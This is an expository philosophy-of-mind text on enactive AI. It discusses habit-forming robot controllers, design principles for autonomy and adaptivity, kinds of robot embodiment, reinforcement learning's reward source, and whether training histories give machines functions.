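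Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran developed this idea in their book *Sensorimotor Life* (2017). *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) defines sensorimotor autonomy as an agent's capacity to sustain and regulate the structures that generate its behaviour. The definition deliberately echoes definitions of life as a chemical network that maintains itself, but it doesn't mention chemistry.

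This kind of autonomy differs from the autonomy of a nervous system. *The Embodied Mind* illustrated autonomy with Bittorio, a simulated ring of cells that change one another's states and also change when they encounter something in their surroundings. Barandiaran objects that Bittorio can't act on those surroundings, so it can't have sensorimotor patterns. He and his colleagues instead simulated a robot that steered towards a light, recorded everything its sensors received, and played the recording to an identical robot. Slight differences in the starting conditions made the second robot's internal activity diverge from the first's. The first robot's characteristic pattern of activity depended on its own movements producing its sensory input.

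In a later simulation, a robot alternated between approaching two lights. Its controller had only three connected oscillators but moved among dozens of patterns of activity, each of which led to certain others. A twin that received the robot's recorded input had different patterns and different transitions between them. The simulation clarifies what a network of sensorimotor patterns could be, but comparing the robot with its twin doesn't show that the patterns need repetition to survive. Barandiaran and the computer scientist Matthew Egbert studied that question in another model.

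### A path through sensorimotor space

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, compare a habit to a path across a field. People walk where the grass is already short, and their walking keeps it short. If they stop using the path, the grass grows back. Egbert and Barandiaran built a robot controller in which the field corresponds to the set of all states the robot's sensors and motors can be in. For a robot with one sensor and one motor, each state is a point on a square, with the sensor reading along one side and the motor setting along the other, both scaled from 0 to 1.

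As the robot moves, the controller records *nodes*. Each node stores a state **p**, the direction and speed **v** with which the state was changing at that moment, and a weight *w*, which starts at 0. How close the robot's current state **x** is to a node is given by:

d(**p**, **x**) = 2 / (1 + exp(1000 ‖**p** − **x**‖²))

This is 1 when the robot is exactly at the node and almost 0 when it is a tenth of the scale away. The node's weight then changes according to a simple rule:

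dw/dt = −1 + 10 · d(**p**, **x**)

The weight falls by 1 in every unit of time, but rises by 9 while the robot's state is exactly at the node. A node therefore keeps its weight if the robot spends about a tenth of its time there. The weight determines the node's strength:

ω(w) = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025 w))

A new node has a strength of 1. Its strength falls to about 0.15 after 1,000 time units without a visit. A node whose weight has risen to 1,000 has a strength of about 1.85.

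The nodes control the motors, whose settings are written **μ**:

d**μ**/dt = (1/φ(**x**)) · Σ ω(w) d(**p**, **x**) [**v** + Γ(**p** − **x**, **v**)], using only the motor parts of the vectors

φ(**x**) = Σ ω(w) d(**p**, **x**)

Γ(**a**, **v**) = **a** − (**a** · **v**/‖**v**‖) **v**/‖**v**‖

The term **v** makes the robot repeat the change it made the last time it was in this state. The term Γ draws it sideways, back onto the old path, without speeding it up or slowing it down along the path. Suppose a robot with two motors and no sensors has a single node at (0.5, 0.5) with **v** = (0, 0.1), and its current state is (0.48, 0.47). The node is 0.02 to the right of the current state and 0.03 above it. The old path runs straight up, so Γ keeps only the 0.02, and the motor settings change at a rate of (0.02, 0.1). The original article misprinted the formula for Γ. Egbert and Barandiaran (2015),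 in *Corrigendum*, give the version above and report that the simulations had used it.

Dividing by φ turns the sum into an average. A weak node can still control the robot if there are no others nearby, but it loses influence once stronger ones appear. When φ falls below 1, the controller records a new node at the current state, so a new path can form as an old one fades. New nodes don't affect the motors for their first 10 time units, because otherwise the robot would follow what it had just done instead of its older paths.

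### What the simulated robots did

In Egbert and Barandiaran's first experiment, a robot moved along a line with a light on it. For 20 time units, a separate program drove it back and forth on one side of the light. The new controller then took over, and the robot kept moving in nearly the same way. When Egbert and Barandiaran moved it back to its starting point, it soon returned to the same rhythm at the same distance from the light.

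They then trained a two-wheeled robot for 100 time units either to approach a light directly, to approach it while wiggling from side to side, or to avoid it. The robot kept up the trained behaviour for longer than the original nodes could have remained effective without visits. The nodes produced behaviour that took the robot back to the states that strengthened the nodes.

Egbert and Barandiaran did not train the robot in the last experiment. They gave its controller 5,000 nodes from random walks through the space of possible states, and repeatedly placed the robot at random positions. They sorted its later movements by eye into five kinds, including a rounded-square circuit around the light. Some habits were temporary. In one simulation, the robot turned in tight loops that drifted towards the light until it reached states where other nodes took over.

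*Using enactive robotics* describes a revised version in which a node stops having any effect once its weight reaches zero, and the robot moves at random in unfamiliar states. The robots could sense a moving source either by its light or by its sound. In one trial, a robot formed several habits, some that followed the light and some that avoided it. It acquired one at about time 250, abandoned it, and took it up again at about time 1,250, before the nodes had disappeared. Across 50 trials with each sense, the robots that used light moved their motors differently from those that used sound. The sensorimotor contingencies had influenced which habits could last, although the controller had no description of those contingencies.

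These experiments show that simple rules can produce patterns that last only because the robot repeats them. They also make it fairly clear what it means to say that a habit isn't just in the head, since the nodes would fade if something stopped the robot from moving in the way that strengthened them. *Using enactive robotics* concludes that such a habit has a problem of its own. The habit has to recur to persist, and the robot's designers gave it no task. A self-driving car that takes someone to a restaurant, by contrast, solves the passenger's problem.

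### Whether a decaying number is precarious

It is less clear that anything is at stake for the robot. Thompson's definition of precariousness holds the other physical conditions fixed. If the computer's normal operation counts as one of those conditions, the nodes seem to meet the definition, because the weights fall when the computer is running and the robot can't perform the habit.

But the weights fall only because the program subtracts from them. If someone saved the computer's memory and switched it off, a weight of 200 would still be 200 a year later, whereas a bacterium whose activity had stopped would have fallen apart. A programmer could delete the −1 from the rule, and the habit would then last without any repetition. Nobody can make a cell last in this way, because its tendency to fall apart isn't a process that someone added. So the robot's habits are precarious within the program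 but not in the physical world.

A pluralist can point out that people's habits also fade partly because of what their bodies do. If doctors could freeze a brain undamaged and revive it a year later, its habits would presumably survive, but we still wouldn't doubt that they had been precarious. *Using enactive robotics* locates precariousness in the link between sensing and moving, and says that even if someone built the robot, its wheels and sensors would not be at stake. A smoker's habit likewise persists without maintaining the smoker's body.

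The monist will answer that a smoker's lungs and brain, unlike the computer, are precarious, and that the habit matters only because it belongs to someone who can die. The main disagreement is over whether precariousness has to extend to the material that supports a habit. If it does, no habit-forming program on an ordinary computer can be autonomous, but if only the habit itself has to be precarious, a program might qualify.

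The second option has an awkward consequence, however. Suppose a program prints a line every second as long as a certain number is above zero. The number falls by one every second, and each printed line raises it by one, so the printing and the number sustain each other. If someone blocks the printing for long enough, the program stops for good. This loop is closed and precarious by the pluralist's standard, but hardly anyone would think that blocking the printing was bad for the program.

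Pluralists therefore need to require more than a single loop. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether autonomy takes one habit or a whole set of habits that regulates itself. By Di Paolo's standard of adaptivity, the robot would have to respond when a habit was fading. In the 2014 model, a habit's nodes lose influence over the robot as they lose weight, so the robot becomes less likely to return to the habit as it comes closer to disappearing. The controller may add new nodes if the robot does return, but nothing makes the robot go back because the habit is fading. Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that they had not yet explored in detail how adaptive habits can be.

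It is also hard to identify anything that is bad for the robot as a whole. If a light-following habit displaces a light-avoiding one, the robot still behaves as coherently as before. Barandiaran describes "mental death" as the irreversible loss of the organisation of behaviour. But if every node in the revised model disappeared, the robot would lose its past way of behaving, start to move at random and be able to form new habits.

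### Whether a simulated habit is a habit

Even a network of habits that regulated itself might not be autonomous if it existed only in a simulation. A simulated bacterium doesn't metabolise, because simulated sugar can't feed anything. But a game of chess on a computer is a real game of chess, because chess consists in a pattern of moves, whatever the pieces are made of. Whether simulated autonomy is real autonomy depends on whether autonomy is more like metabolism or more like chess.

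Autopoietic enactivists define autonomy by organisation, so a simulation might seem able to be autonomous, just as a computer can play a real game of chess. The dependence between nodes and movement in Egbert and Barandiaran's simulation is real in one sense, since changing the numbers for the nodes changes the later numbers for the robot's position. But these numbers stand for a position only because Egbert and Barandiaran use them that way. There is no physical robot or light. Calling the pattern a habit of following a light therefore depends on an interpretation that a real habit wouldn't need.

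Engineers could answer the objection about simulation by putting the controller in a real robot with a real lamp. The robot's movement would then change the light that reached its sensors, whether or not anyone was there to interpret it. But the weights would still fall only because of an instruction in the program, so the objection about precariousness would remain. Egbert and Barandiaran call their simulation a proof of concept, state that it includes no thermodynamics, and don't claim to have created a living thing. They compare habits with metabolism because both persist only through continual activity.

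They also quote an earlier remark by Di Paolo that we may provide robots "not with *life*, but with the mechanisms for acquiring a *way of life*". Di Paolo and Iizuka simulated an agent that could give itself instructions, and took its fragility to show that autonomy has to be a property of a system's organisation, not one of its functions. If they are right, engineers can't make a robot autonomous just by adding a component that chooses its goals. A habit-forming controller is more promising, because nobody specifies which habits will survive. But its designers do specify how fast nodes fade and how repetition strengthens them, so the robot helps shape its habits without producing the mechanism that makes them possible.

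### What the answers imply for a habit-forming robot

On the monist view, a robot with Egbert and Barandiaran's controller would be a useful model of an animal's habits, but nothing would be good or bad for it. More sensors, more memory or a larger set of habits wouldn't change this. For that to change, the robot would need a body that depended on its own activity to hold together, and some monists would ask for a metabolism as well. Without such a body, it would also lack the kind of self that Thompson thinks perception requires, even if it was good at finding the light.

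On Barandiaran's view, a physical robot could be an agent without being alive, provided that its habits sustained one another and it acted to preserve them as a whole. Existing models don't meet this condition, though engineers could try to build one that did. Switching off such a robot for a week would only interrupt its activity, as long as its memory remained intact. Erasing its habits would destroy the agent, even if the motors, sensors and program were undamaged, because the agent would consist in the habits it had developed. For the same reason, copying only its program to an identical robot would not reproduce the agent.

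Di Paolo and Iizuka's position leaves open whether such a robot is possible. An engineer who accepts it would have to show that the robot's organisation produced its identity, and purposeful-looking behaviour would not be enough to show this. Even a successful demonstration would not settle whether the robot felt anything, just as a bacterium's autonomy does not settle whether the bacterium feels anything.

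## Design principles for enactive AI and grades of robot embodiment

Di Paolo and Iizuka warned engineers that adding a goal-choosing component would not make a robot autonomous. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, looked for an alternative and turned the autopoietic strand's account of agency into two design principles. They wanted machines that would help explain natural minds, and accepted that someone who only needs a useful device may have no reason to follow the principles.

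### Whose goals a robot pursues

By then, roboticists who had followed Brooks had developed what Froese and Ziemke call embodied AI. These roboticists designed robots around closed sensorimotor loops, in which a robot's movements change what its sensors receive and its sensor readings change how it moves. Froese and Ziemke regard a closed loop as necessary for purposeful behaviour but not sufficient, because a loop can work perfectly well while serving someone else's goals.

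A thermostat has a closed loop, because the heating it switches on changes the temperature it senses. The AI researcher Franklin claimed that even a thermostat has one overriding concern, "what to do next". Froese and Ziemke reply that the thermostat's agenda comes from its human designer, and that talk of its concern is only a metaphor.

Froese and Ziemke think building in motives doesn't help. They discuss Parisi's example of a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but they are hunger and thirst only to the people who interpret them that way. Froese and Ziemke object in the same way to "value systems", components that give a robot feedback on its own actions, because these make the path from sensors to motors more complicated without giving the robot a stake in the result.

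A defender of Parisi could say that labels don't matter in animals either. An animal's thirst signal concerns water because it rises when the body is short of water and leads the animal to drink, and a robot could have a coolant signal that works the same way. Froese and Ziemke therefore need to explain why a water shortage is bad for the animal in a way that a coolant shortage isn't for the robot.

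Froese and Ziemke take their explanation from Jonas, who compared organisms with a target-seeking torpedo. A feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, but an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". They call the machine's way of existing "being by being" and the organism's "being by doing".

Bacterial spores complicate Jonas's contrast. They can show almost no activity for years and then revive, so a living thing can also exist at rest. Froese and Ziemke could answer that earlier activity built the spore's protective coat, and that the revived bacterium must resume rebuilding itself or die. A robot has no such need even while it is working. The difference between organisms and robots would then lie in what each must do while active, rather than in whether it can stop.

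Froese and Ziemke concede that the step from a precarious existence to a meaningful perspective is not logically necessary. They also accept that it doesn't explain why there is something it is like to be an organism, and ask readers to judge the step by the coherence of the theory it supports. A critic can therefore agree that robots and organisms exist in different ways and still doubt that meaning depends on this difference.

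### Autonomy and adaptivity as design principles

Froese and Ziemke's principle EAI-1 requires an artificial system to be "capable of generating its own systemic identity at some level of description". This is autonomy in the enactive sense, which includes precariousness. They call it *constitutive* autonomy because roboticists often use "autonomous" for any machine that works unsupervised.

The phrase "at some level of description" is included because a machine can look different depending on what an observer counts as the system. Melhuish and colleagues designed a robot called EcoBot-II to power itself with fuel cells in which microbes turn unrefined biomass into electricity. The robot doesn't produce itself, and Froese and Ziemke agree with its designers that it is a partnership between a robot and microbes. But if a later version could run entirely on food it gathered, foraging would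 feed the microbes, the microbes would power the foraging, and both would stop if the food ran out. Froese and Ziemke suggest that this pattern of activity, not the robot, would then be the autonomous system.

*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) examines a similar idea, that designers should aim for self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor interaction that could ground an agent's values. The habits Egbert and Barandiaran simulated are the most developed attempt at such patterns.

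The other principle, EAI-2, applies Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity to the sensorimotor loop. The system must be able to "actively regulate its ongoing sensorimotor interaction in relation to a viability constraint". Froese and Ziemke deliberately left "viability constraint" vague. If a designer or an evolutionary program imposes the limit, researchers can still use the system to study regulation by itself. If the limit follows from the system's own identity, the system must also be autonomous. Froese and Ziemke required both autonomy and adaptivity for sense-making, but they didn't claim that the two were sufficient for agency and expected to add further requirements.

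An example from Bourgine and Stewart shows why an imposed limit is not enough. Under their definition of cognition, a robot moving about on a table is cognitive if it neither stops nor falls off. Froese and Ziemke imagine the experimenter adding a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. By the definition, the robot would cease to be cognitive when it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot.

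*Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau, 2009) credits Froese and Ziemke with five principles, although Froese and Ziemke's published article contains only two. EAI-1a requires an agent to be capable of "generating its own systemic identity", and EAI-1b requires it to be capable of "changing" that identity. De Loor and colleagues describe EAI-1b as a compromise, because EAI-1a is so difficult to implement. EAI-2a and EAI-2b apply the same two requirements to the agent's "sensorimotor identity". EAI-3 requires the agent to "actively regulate its structural coupling" (the mutual influence between agent and surroundings) in relation to a viability constraint.

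The longer list helps because a machine might change its identity without having generated it. A robot that learns a new way of moving could perhaps satisfy EAI-2b, but its designers supplied the sensors, motors and learning rule it started with.

De Loor and colleagues think that the principles neglect the environment. An organism alters its surroundings, which then require the organism to change, and this shared history cannot be reversed. They propose that people should interact with an artificial system as it develops, guiding it towards more complex behaviour. This would also address their worry that a machine left to itself in a virtual world might develop meanings irrelevant to anyone else. But such guidance seems to make the principle of autonomy harder to satisfy, since the people providing it would also be shaping the machine's goals.

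### Why autonomy is the hard part

Froese and Ziemke call the principle of autonomy the "hard problem of enactive AI". If an engineer chooses and assembles a system's parts, the engineer has decided what the system is. In artificial evolution, a program tries out many variations and keeps the ones that perform best, but a designer still has to specify, at least roughly, what individuals the program will score and copy. Froese and Ziemke conclude that the principle appears to rule out both methods.

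They think engineers would need what they call second-order emergence. A roboticist usually designs an agent and lets its behaviour emerge from its interactions with the environment. Under the principle of autonomy, the roboticist could only design conditions in which an agent forms itself, and would have to hope that the agent then behaved as intended.

In return, such an agent should be harder to break. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room but does nothing to maintain itself. An autopoietic system regulates its own organisation, including the mechanisms that do the regulating.

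Researchers on artificial life have come closest to meeting the principle, with simulated cells. Bourgine and Stewart modelled a spherical membrane made of a component C. A substrate A passes through the membrane from outside, and C helps pairs of A combine into B, which can't pass through an intact membrane. Occasionally a piece of C decays and leaves a hole, and a B that meets the hole turns into C and plugs it. The membrane therefore keeps in the material that repairs it. If a hole grows too large, B may escape before it can repair it.

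This cell does little besides maintain itself. Ikegami and Suzuki simulated a similar one whose membrane could shift as pieces joined and left it. When there was more substrate on one side, the cell moved towards that side, because its membrane broke and mended more often on the opposite side. They had written rules for the pieces of membrane and none for where the cell should go. But the cell didn't regulate its movement according to how it was faring, so it lacked adaptivity. In 2009, Froese and Ziemke knew of no artificial system that both generated its own identity and regulated its interactions adaptively.

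Froese and Ziemke describe two further obstacles. A membrane helps an observer to recognise an autonomous cell, but nobody had worked out how to recognise an autonomous pattern of behaviour. Nor was it clear what counts as a single process once a model leaves out the physics. Enactivists also disagree about whether a simulation of an autonomous system is itself autonomous. Froese and Ziemke don't try to settle this, and treat simulations as tools for thinking through a theory. Their principles therefore give engineers a clear goal, but no reliable way to test whether a system meets it.

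### Di Paolo's homeostatic robot

Adaptivity has proved easier to study. The best-known model is a simulated robot that Di Paolo built in 2000, which Froese and Ziemke describe in detail. People can adapt to distorting glasses, though evolution can't have prepared anyone for wearing them, which suggests that the adaptation depends on some general feature of how organisms work. Taylor, drawing on Ashby's cybernetics, had proposed that when a disruption makes processes inside an organism unstable, they keep changing until they are stable again, and behaviour recovers with them.

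Di Paolo's robot had a light sensor on each side and a network of artificial neurons that controlled its movement. When a light appeared, the robot had to approach it. The light then disappeared and another appeared some distance away. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to select robots that were good at reaching the lights and at keeping each neuron's average firing rate within set bounds.

The bounds also controlled learning. Whenever a neuron's firing rate went outside them, a rule changed the strength of the connections leading into that neuron. Artificial evolution had produced this rule.

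Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. In a simplified version of the robot, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. A light on the left excites the left sensor, which speeds up the right wheel and turns the robot left towards the light. After the swap, the sensor on the left drives the left wheel, so the robot turns away.

Di Paolo's robots also began by avoiding the light. This pushed the firing rates of their neurons out of bounds, so their connections changed until the firing rates returned to normal. Some of the robots were then approaching lights again. According to Froese and Ziemke, the same kind of recovery occurred after other disruptions that the robots had never encountered.

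Each neuron responded only to its own firing rate, and no part of the robot detected that the sensors had been swapped. Behaviour recovered because evolution had happened to link steady firing to approaching lights. Froese and Ziemke point out that this link is largely arbitrary. The neurons could also reach steady firing with connections that did not bring the robot to the lights, which may be why only some of the robots recovered.

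By the 2009 principles, the robot has a weak form of adaptivity and no autonomy. It regulates its interactions, but Di Paolo imposed the bounds on its neurons' firing rates, and a neuron could exceed them for an hour without endangering the robot. The robot also does not fit Di Paolo's later definition of adaptivity, on which a system responds to danger before it reaches the limits of its viability. Its connections change only after a firing rate goes out of bounds. This would fit the definition if going out of bounds were an early warning of a more serious limit, but the robot has no such limit.

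Froese and Ziemke still think it is legitimate to study regulation separately from life. They cite Barandiaran and Moreno's argument that an organism's regulating mechanisms must be partly distinct from its metabolism, since a mechanism has to differ from what it monitors. The robot is also relevant to sensorimotor enactivism, because it regains a skill after its sensorimotor contingencies change. This suggests how a perceiver could relearn a skill without first working out what had gone wrong, but it doesn't bear on whether the world would look normal again.

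### What kind of body a robot has

The two principles do not specify whether a robot should have legs, or any body at all. In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, Ziemke (2003) had found that researchers who agreed that cognition must be embodied used "embodied" in at least six different senses.

The broadest notion of embodiment is structural coupling. Quick and colleagues define a system as embodied in an environment if each can affect the other's state. Their example was a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, since the outcrop and the wind disturb each other. Software can also be embodied in this sense. Ziemke doubts that this notion is of much use to cognitive science, because it doesn't distinguish systems that think from rocks.

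A system has *historical embodiment* if its present form or competence results from a history of interaction with its surroundings. Living things are the obvious example, but Riegler, whose definition Ziemke discusses, allows that a program could qualify if it organised itself and nobody explicitly designed it.

*Physical embodiment* requires a material body. This excludes software but includes chairs and tables. Some roboticists, including Brooks, also require sensors and motors. Ziemke doesn't treat this as a separate kind of embodiment because he finds it hard to say exactly how a sensor differs from anything else through which the world affects a system.

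*Organismoid embodiment* requires a body that resembles an organism's in form or in its ways of sensing and moving. A simple example is a Khepera, a small wheeled robot that Lund, Webb and Hallam used to model how crickets find one another by sound. It looked nothing like a cricket, but its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing helped pick out the right sound frequencies, so the robot needed less internal processing. Cog, a humanoid robot, was at the other extreme. Brooks and colleagues built it because they thought research on human-level cognition needed human-like machines.

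*Organismic embodiment* requires a living body. Ziemke draws on Maturana and Varela and on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who pointed out that a watchmaker makes the parts of a watch before assembling them, whereas a newt grows its organs from a single cell. In 2003, Ziemke concluded that only biological organisms had this kind of embodiment, but he didn't rule out future artificial autopoietic systems, perhaps made of self-repairing materials.

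*Social embodiment* concerns the role of posture, gesture and facial expression in social interaction, as when someone unconsciously copies another person's posture. Ziemke notes that this is a claim about what bodies do, not about what kind of body cognition requires. He leaves open whether a robot could be socially embodied.

The six kinds are not successive grades, because a self-organising program has a history but no physical body, while a chair has a physical body without the relevant history. Structural coupling and organismic embodiment come from the theory of autopoiesis. Organismoid embodiment fits the sensorimotor strand best, because where the eyes, ears and limbs are placed determines which contingencies a perceiver can master. Historical embodiment comes closest to what Hutto and Myin later made central, although Ziemke took it partly from *The Embodied Mind*. Physical embodiment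 owes more to robotics than to any kind of enactivism.

Ziemke admits that he gives no argument for why the more demanding kinds of body should produce a different kind of cognition. He also thinks equating cognition with life partly avoids the question of what makes human cognition especially interesting. So a robot's place in his scheme describes its body, and a further theory is needed to explain why that body matters for cognition.

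### Reinforcement learning and the source of reward

Computer scientists have begun to apply enactive ideas to current machine learning methods. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) select four of these ideas: experience, action–perception inseparability, autonomy and embodiment. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Rafiee and Sutton find that reinforcement learning comes closer to the four ideas than most AI does, but falls short on each.

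Rafiee and Sutton use *experience* to mean a continual exchange in which the agent acts, sees what happens and adjusts. In most supervised learning, people collect and label the data beforehand, whereas a reinforcement learner gathers its own data by acting and can keep doing so as it improves. They count this as a partial match with the enactive idea of experience, which is also skilful, embodied and subject to norms of success and failure. The enactive idea comes from phenomenology and *The Embodied Mind*, and the autopoietic and sensorimotor strands share it.

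*Action–perception inseparability* comes from the sensorimotor strand, and Rafiee and Sutton rely on Noë for it. They illustrate it with an example from Goddu, Noë and Thompson. A system that has watched many traffic lights may predict correctly that yellow follows green. But it has not learned how to change the sequence, so it could not stop the traffic or trigger the crossing signal if the light broke. Some reinforcement learners do learn how their actions alter what they sense, as Maye and Engel's robots did when they learned to tell walls from balls by pushing them. Rafiee and Sutton find, however, that reinforcement learning still typically treats perception as a stage before action.

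*Autonomy* comes from the autopoietic strand, through Jonas and Di Paolo. Rafiee and Sutton divide it into two questions, whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standard of evaluation is its own. In their view, a supervised learner does neither, since it finds out whether an answer is right only from a label that somebody supplies. A control system, such as a thermostat, can at least register how far it is from its target at each moment. A reinforcement learner can go further and evaluate a whole course of action by its total reward, in which later rewards usually count for less:

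r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are successive rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that takes an easy route and receives 2 at once and nothing later has a total of 2. On a harder route it receives nothing for two steps and then 10, which is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The robot can learn to prefer the harder route even though it gives no reward at first.

But the engineers decide which behavior gets the reward of 10. If they gave it for avoiding a lamp instead of reaching it, the same robot would learn to avoid lamps, and nothing about the robot would make either behavior better for it than the other. Froese and Ziemke found the same problem in the table-top robot, whose limits the experimenter could redraw at will.

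If Degenaar and O'Regan are right that an aim can be a system's own even though evolution or a designer put it there, enactivists can't object to a robot's reward merely because an engineer chose it. They can still object that a living body needs food, such as sugar, to survive, whereas a robot's continued existence usually doesn't depend on its reward.

Rafiee and Sutton consider methods that loosen the designer's control. With intrinsic motivation, for instance, a robot receives a reward for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings, so it may practise skills that nobody specified. They regard this as a step towards autonomy, though not full autonomy, because the designers chose to reward improvement, so the standards still don't arise from the agent's own organisation.

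In Rafiee and Sutton's sense of *embodiment*, the body determines which sensorimotor contingencies there are to master, and it is also what a living thing produces and maintains. They complain that robotics often treats the body as a device for carrying out plans the controller has already made. They see a better model in soft robotics, where the physical give of the body can simplify control.

Rafiee and Sutton reject the classical idea that perception consists of building accurate internal representations, but they don't take up Hutto and Myin's question of how any state could have content. None of their four criteria is specific to the radical strand. They also acknowledge that they haven't made the criteria measurable.

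### Grading a warehouse robot

According to Rafiee and Sutton, many robots still have separate modules for perception, planning and control, and developers rely heavily on simulation and on training before deployment. To see how the criteria apply to such a robot, suppose engineers reward a simulated humanoid for carrying boxes across a warehouse without falling, then install the trained controller in a physical robot. One module uses the cameras to locate a box, another plans a route, and a third moves the limbs. When the battery runs low, the robot walks to a charger.

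| Criterion | Closest strand | How the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | Autopoietic | Meets it, as a granite outcrop does |
| Historical embodiment | Radical | Partly: practice shaped the controller, but engineers designed the body |
| Physical embodiment | None in particular | Meets it |
| Organismoid embodiment | Sensorimotor | Meets it, with human-like limbs |
| Organismic embodiment | Autopoietic | Fails |
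| Social embodiment | None in particular | Fails, unless posture or gesture affects its dealings with people |
| Generating its own identity (EAI-1) | Autopoietic | Fails |
| Regulating its interactions (EAI-2) | Autopoietic | Weakly, within limits that engineers set |
| Experience | Autopoietic and sensorimotor | Partly: it learned by trial and error, but in simulation and before it started work |
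| Action–perception inseparability | Sensorimotor | Weakly: it locates the box first and then moves |
| Autonomy | Autopoietic | Partly: it learned from the results of its actions, but engineers chose the reward |
| Embodiment | Sensorimotor and autopoietic | Partly: the body carries out plans made elsewhere |

The table has separate rows for autonomy because Rafiee and Sutton give partial credit to a system that evaluates its own behaviour, whereas Froese and Ziemke give none unless the system generates its own identity. Bourgine and Stewart's simulated cell would have nearly the opposite grades to the humanoid. It has no physical body and can't move around, but it models the self-production that the humanoid lacks. Giving a robot more human-like hands would therefore bring it no closer to autonomy.

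Engineers could raise several of the robot's grades by familiar methods. They could let it keep learning in the warehouse, which would improve its grade for experience. They could train it to tip a box or walk round it to find out what is inside, so that looking and handling became one activity. A controller like Di Paolo's might let it recover if someone reconnected its cameras the wrong way round. A sensorimotor enactivist would take these changes seriously because they let the robot use its skills in more situations, but an autopoietic enactivist would say that the robot still had nothing at stake.

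Rafiee and Sutton suggest that self-maintenance for such a machine could mean maintaining its battery state, hardware integrity or learned competence. Battery state is the weakest candidate by Froese and Ziemke's standard, because a robot with a flat battery still exists and can be recharged. Hardware integrity would be a better candidate if the robot had to replace its own worn joints to keep working, and needed working joints to replace them. Learned competence would qualify only if the robot's skills faded without use and it acted to maintain them, which Egbert and Barandiaran's robots did not yet do.

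## Whether a machine's training history could give it a basic mind

The warehouse robot does badly by autopoietic standards because it has nothing at stake. Radical enactivists would instead ask about its history. Hutto and Myin hold that the history behind a creature's response determines what the response is directed at, and they call this contentless directedness Ur-intentionality. The robot's training is also a history that shaped its responses, so it might seem to give the robot a basic mind.

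### What Hutto and Myin have written about machines

Hutto and Myin seem to have written little about robots, and nothing that directly asks whether an AI system could have a basic mind. Mohan Matthen (2014), in *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, complains that their first book leans on three roboticists of the 1990s instead of arguing for its positive view. The three are Brooks, Barbara Webb, who built the cricket robots, and Randall Beer, who used artificial evolution to produce controllers for simulated agents. Matthen quotes Hutto and Myin's summary that "continuous, temporally extended interactions", rather than stored knowledge, guide Brooks's robots. The robots illustrate how much a system can do without inner descriptions. It doesn't follow that they have minds, and Hutto and Myin's book defines mentality by how "organisms interact with their environments".

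Hutto and Myin come closest to the subject of computers in *The cognitive basis of computation* (2019), a chapter with Anco Peeters and Farid Zahnoun. They find no compelling reason to think that brains compute, and ask whether computation, "natural and artificial", might depend on cognition instead of explaining it. If it does, running a program can't be what gives a robot a mind, though the robot might still have one because of what it does and how it came to do it.

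In a passage that Abramova and Villalobos quote, Hutto and Satne wrote that biology can reveal what the ancestors of "a particular sort of device" targeted. "Device" here means a mechanism in an organism, not a machine. According to *Behaviourism Redux*, Hutto and Satne also accept that learning histories can explain why organisms respond to some things and not others. In the comments on Hutto and Myin's post, Myin extends his view of the songbird to a dog that learns to recognise someone. He thinks the dog acquires a capacity through changes in its wiring.

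Training also changes the connections in an artificial network. We have to infer from Hutto and Myin's premises whether their account extends to these changes, and the answer depends on which kinds of history can give a response a function.

### Two ways to make a robot approach a lamp

Ziemke and Sharkey point out in *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* that robots can acquire their behaviour through artificial evolution or through learning. Suppose engineers make two robots that approach a lamp, one by each method.

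The *evolved controller* comes from a population of 100 controllers with random connections, each tested in a simulated room. Ten tend to turn towards the light and reach the lamp in 80 percent of trials. The other 90 reach it in 20 percent. A program then copies controllers into the next generation in proportion to their success rates. The light-seekers' share rises from 10 percent to 31 percent, then to 64 and 88 percent, because the ratio of light-seekers to the rest quadruples each generation.

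For the *trained controller*, the engineers start with a single controller that is equally likely to turn towards the light or away from it. It has a preference *h* for each response, and the probability of turning towards the light is:

p(towards) = exp(h₁) / (exp(h₁) + exp(h₂))

Both preferences start at 0, so each response has a probability of 0.5. After each trial, the program adds r(1 − p) to the preference for the response the robot made and subtracts the same amount from the other preference. Here *p* is the probability of the response it made, and *r* is the reward, which is 1 if the robot reaches the lamp and 0 otherwise. If the robot turns towards the light and reaches the lamp, the preferences become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of turning towards the light rises to 0.73. A second success raises it to 0.82.

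Suppose both methods produce controllers with exactly the same connections, and the engineers install them in two identical physical robots. The robots would behave alike and differ only in their pasts.

### What each robot's behaviour is for

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe the classical account of functions, on which a trait's function is what it did during natural selection. In Millikan's version, from *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), a thing has a function, roughly, if it is a copy of earlier things and exists partly because those things had a certain effect.

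The evolved controller meets Millikan's condition. Its connections are copies of earlier connections, which the program copied because they took simulated robots to the lamp. If the condition is right, those connections are for turning towards the light, even though a computer did the copying.

The trained controller has no ancestors, but Millikan also describes *derived* functions, which a new thing gets from whatever produced it. A chameleon's skin may show a pattern no chameleon has displayed before. The pattern is still for hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it is for matching the skin to the background. A rat's new habit can also get a function from the rat's evolved capacity to learn. The robot's training program, however, got its function from the engineers who wrote it, so the trained controller's function depends on what they intended, as a newly invented can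 opener's does on its inventor's intentions.

If the engineers then copied the trained controller into a thousand other robots because it worked, the copies would satisfy Millikan's basic condition. Mass-produced can openers also satisfy it, since manufacturers keep making them because earlier ones opened cans.

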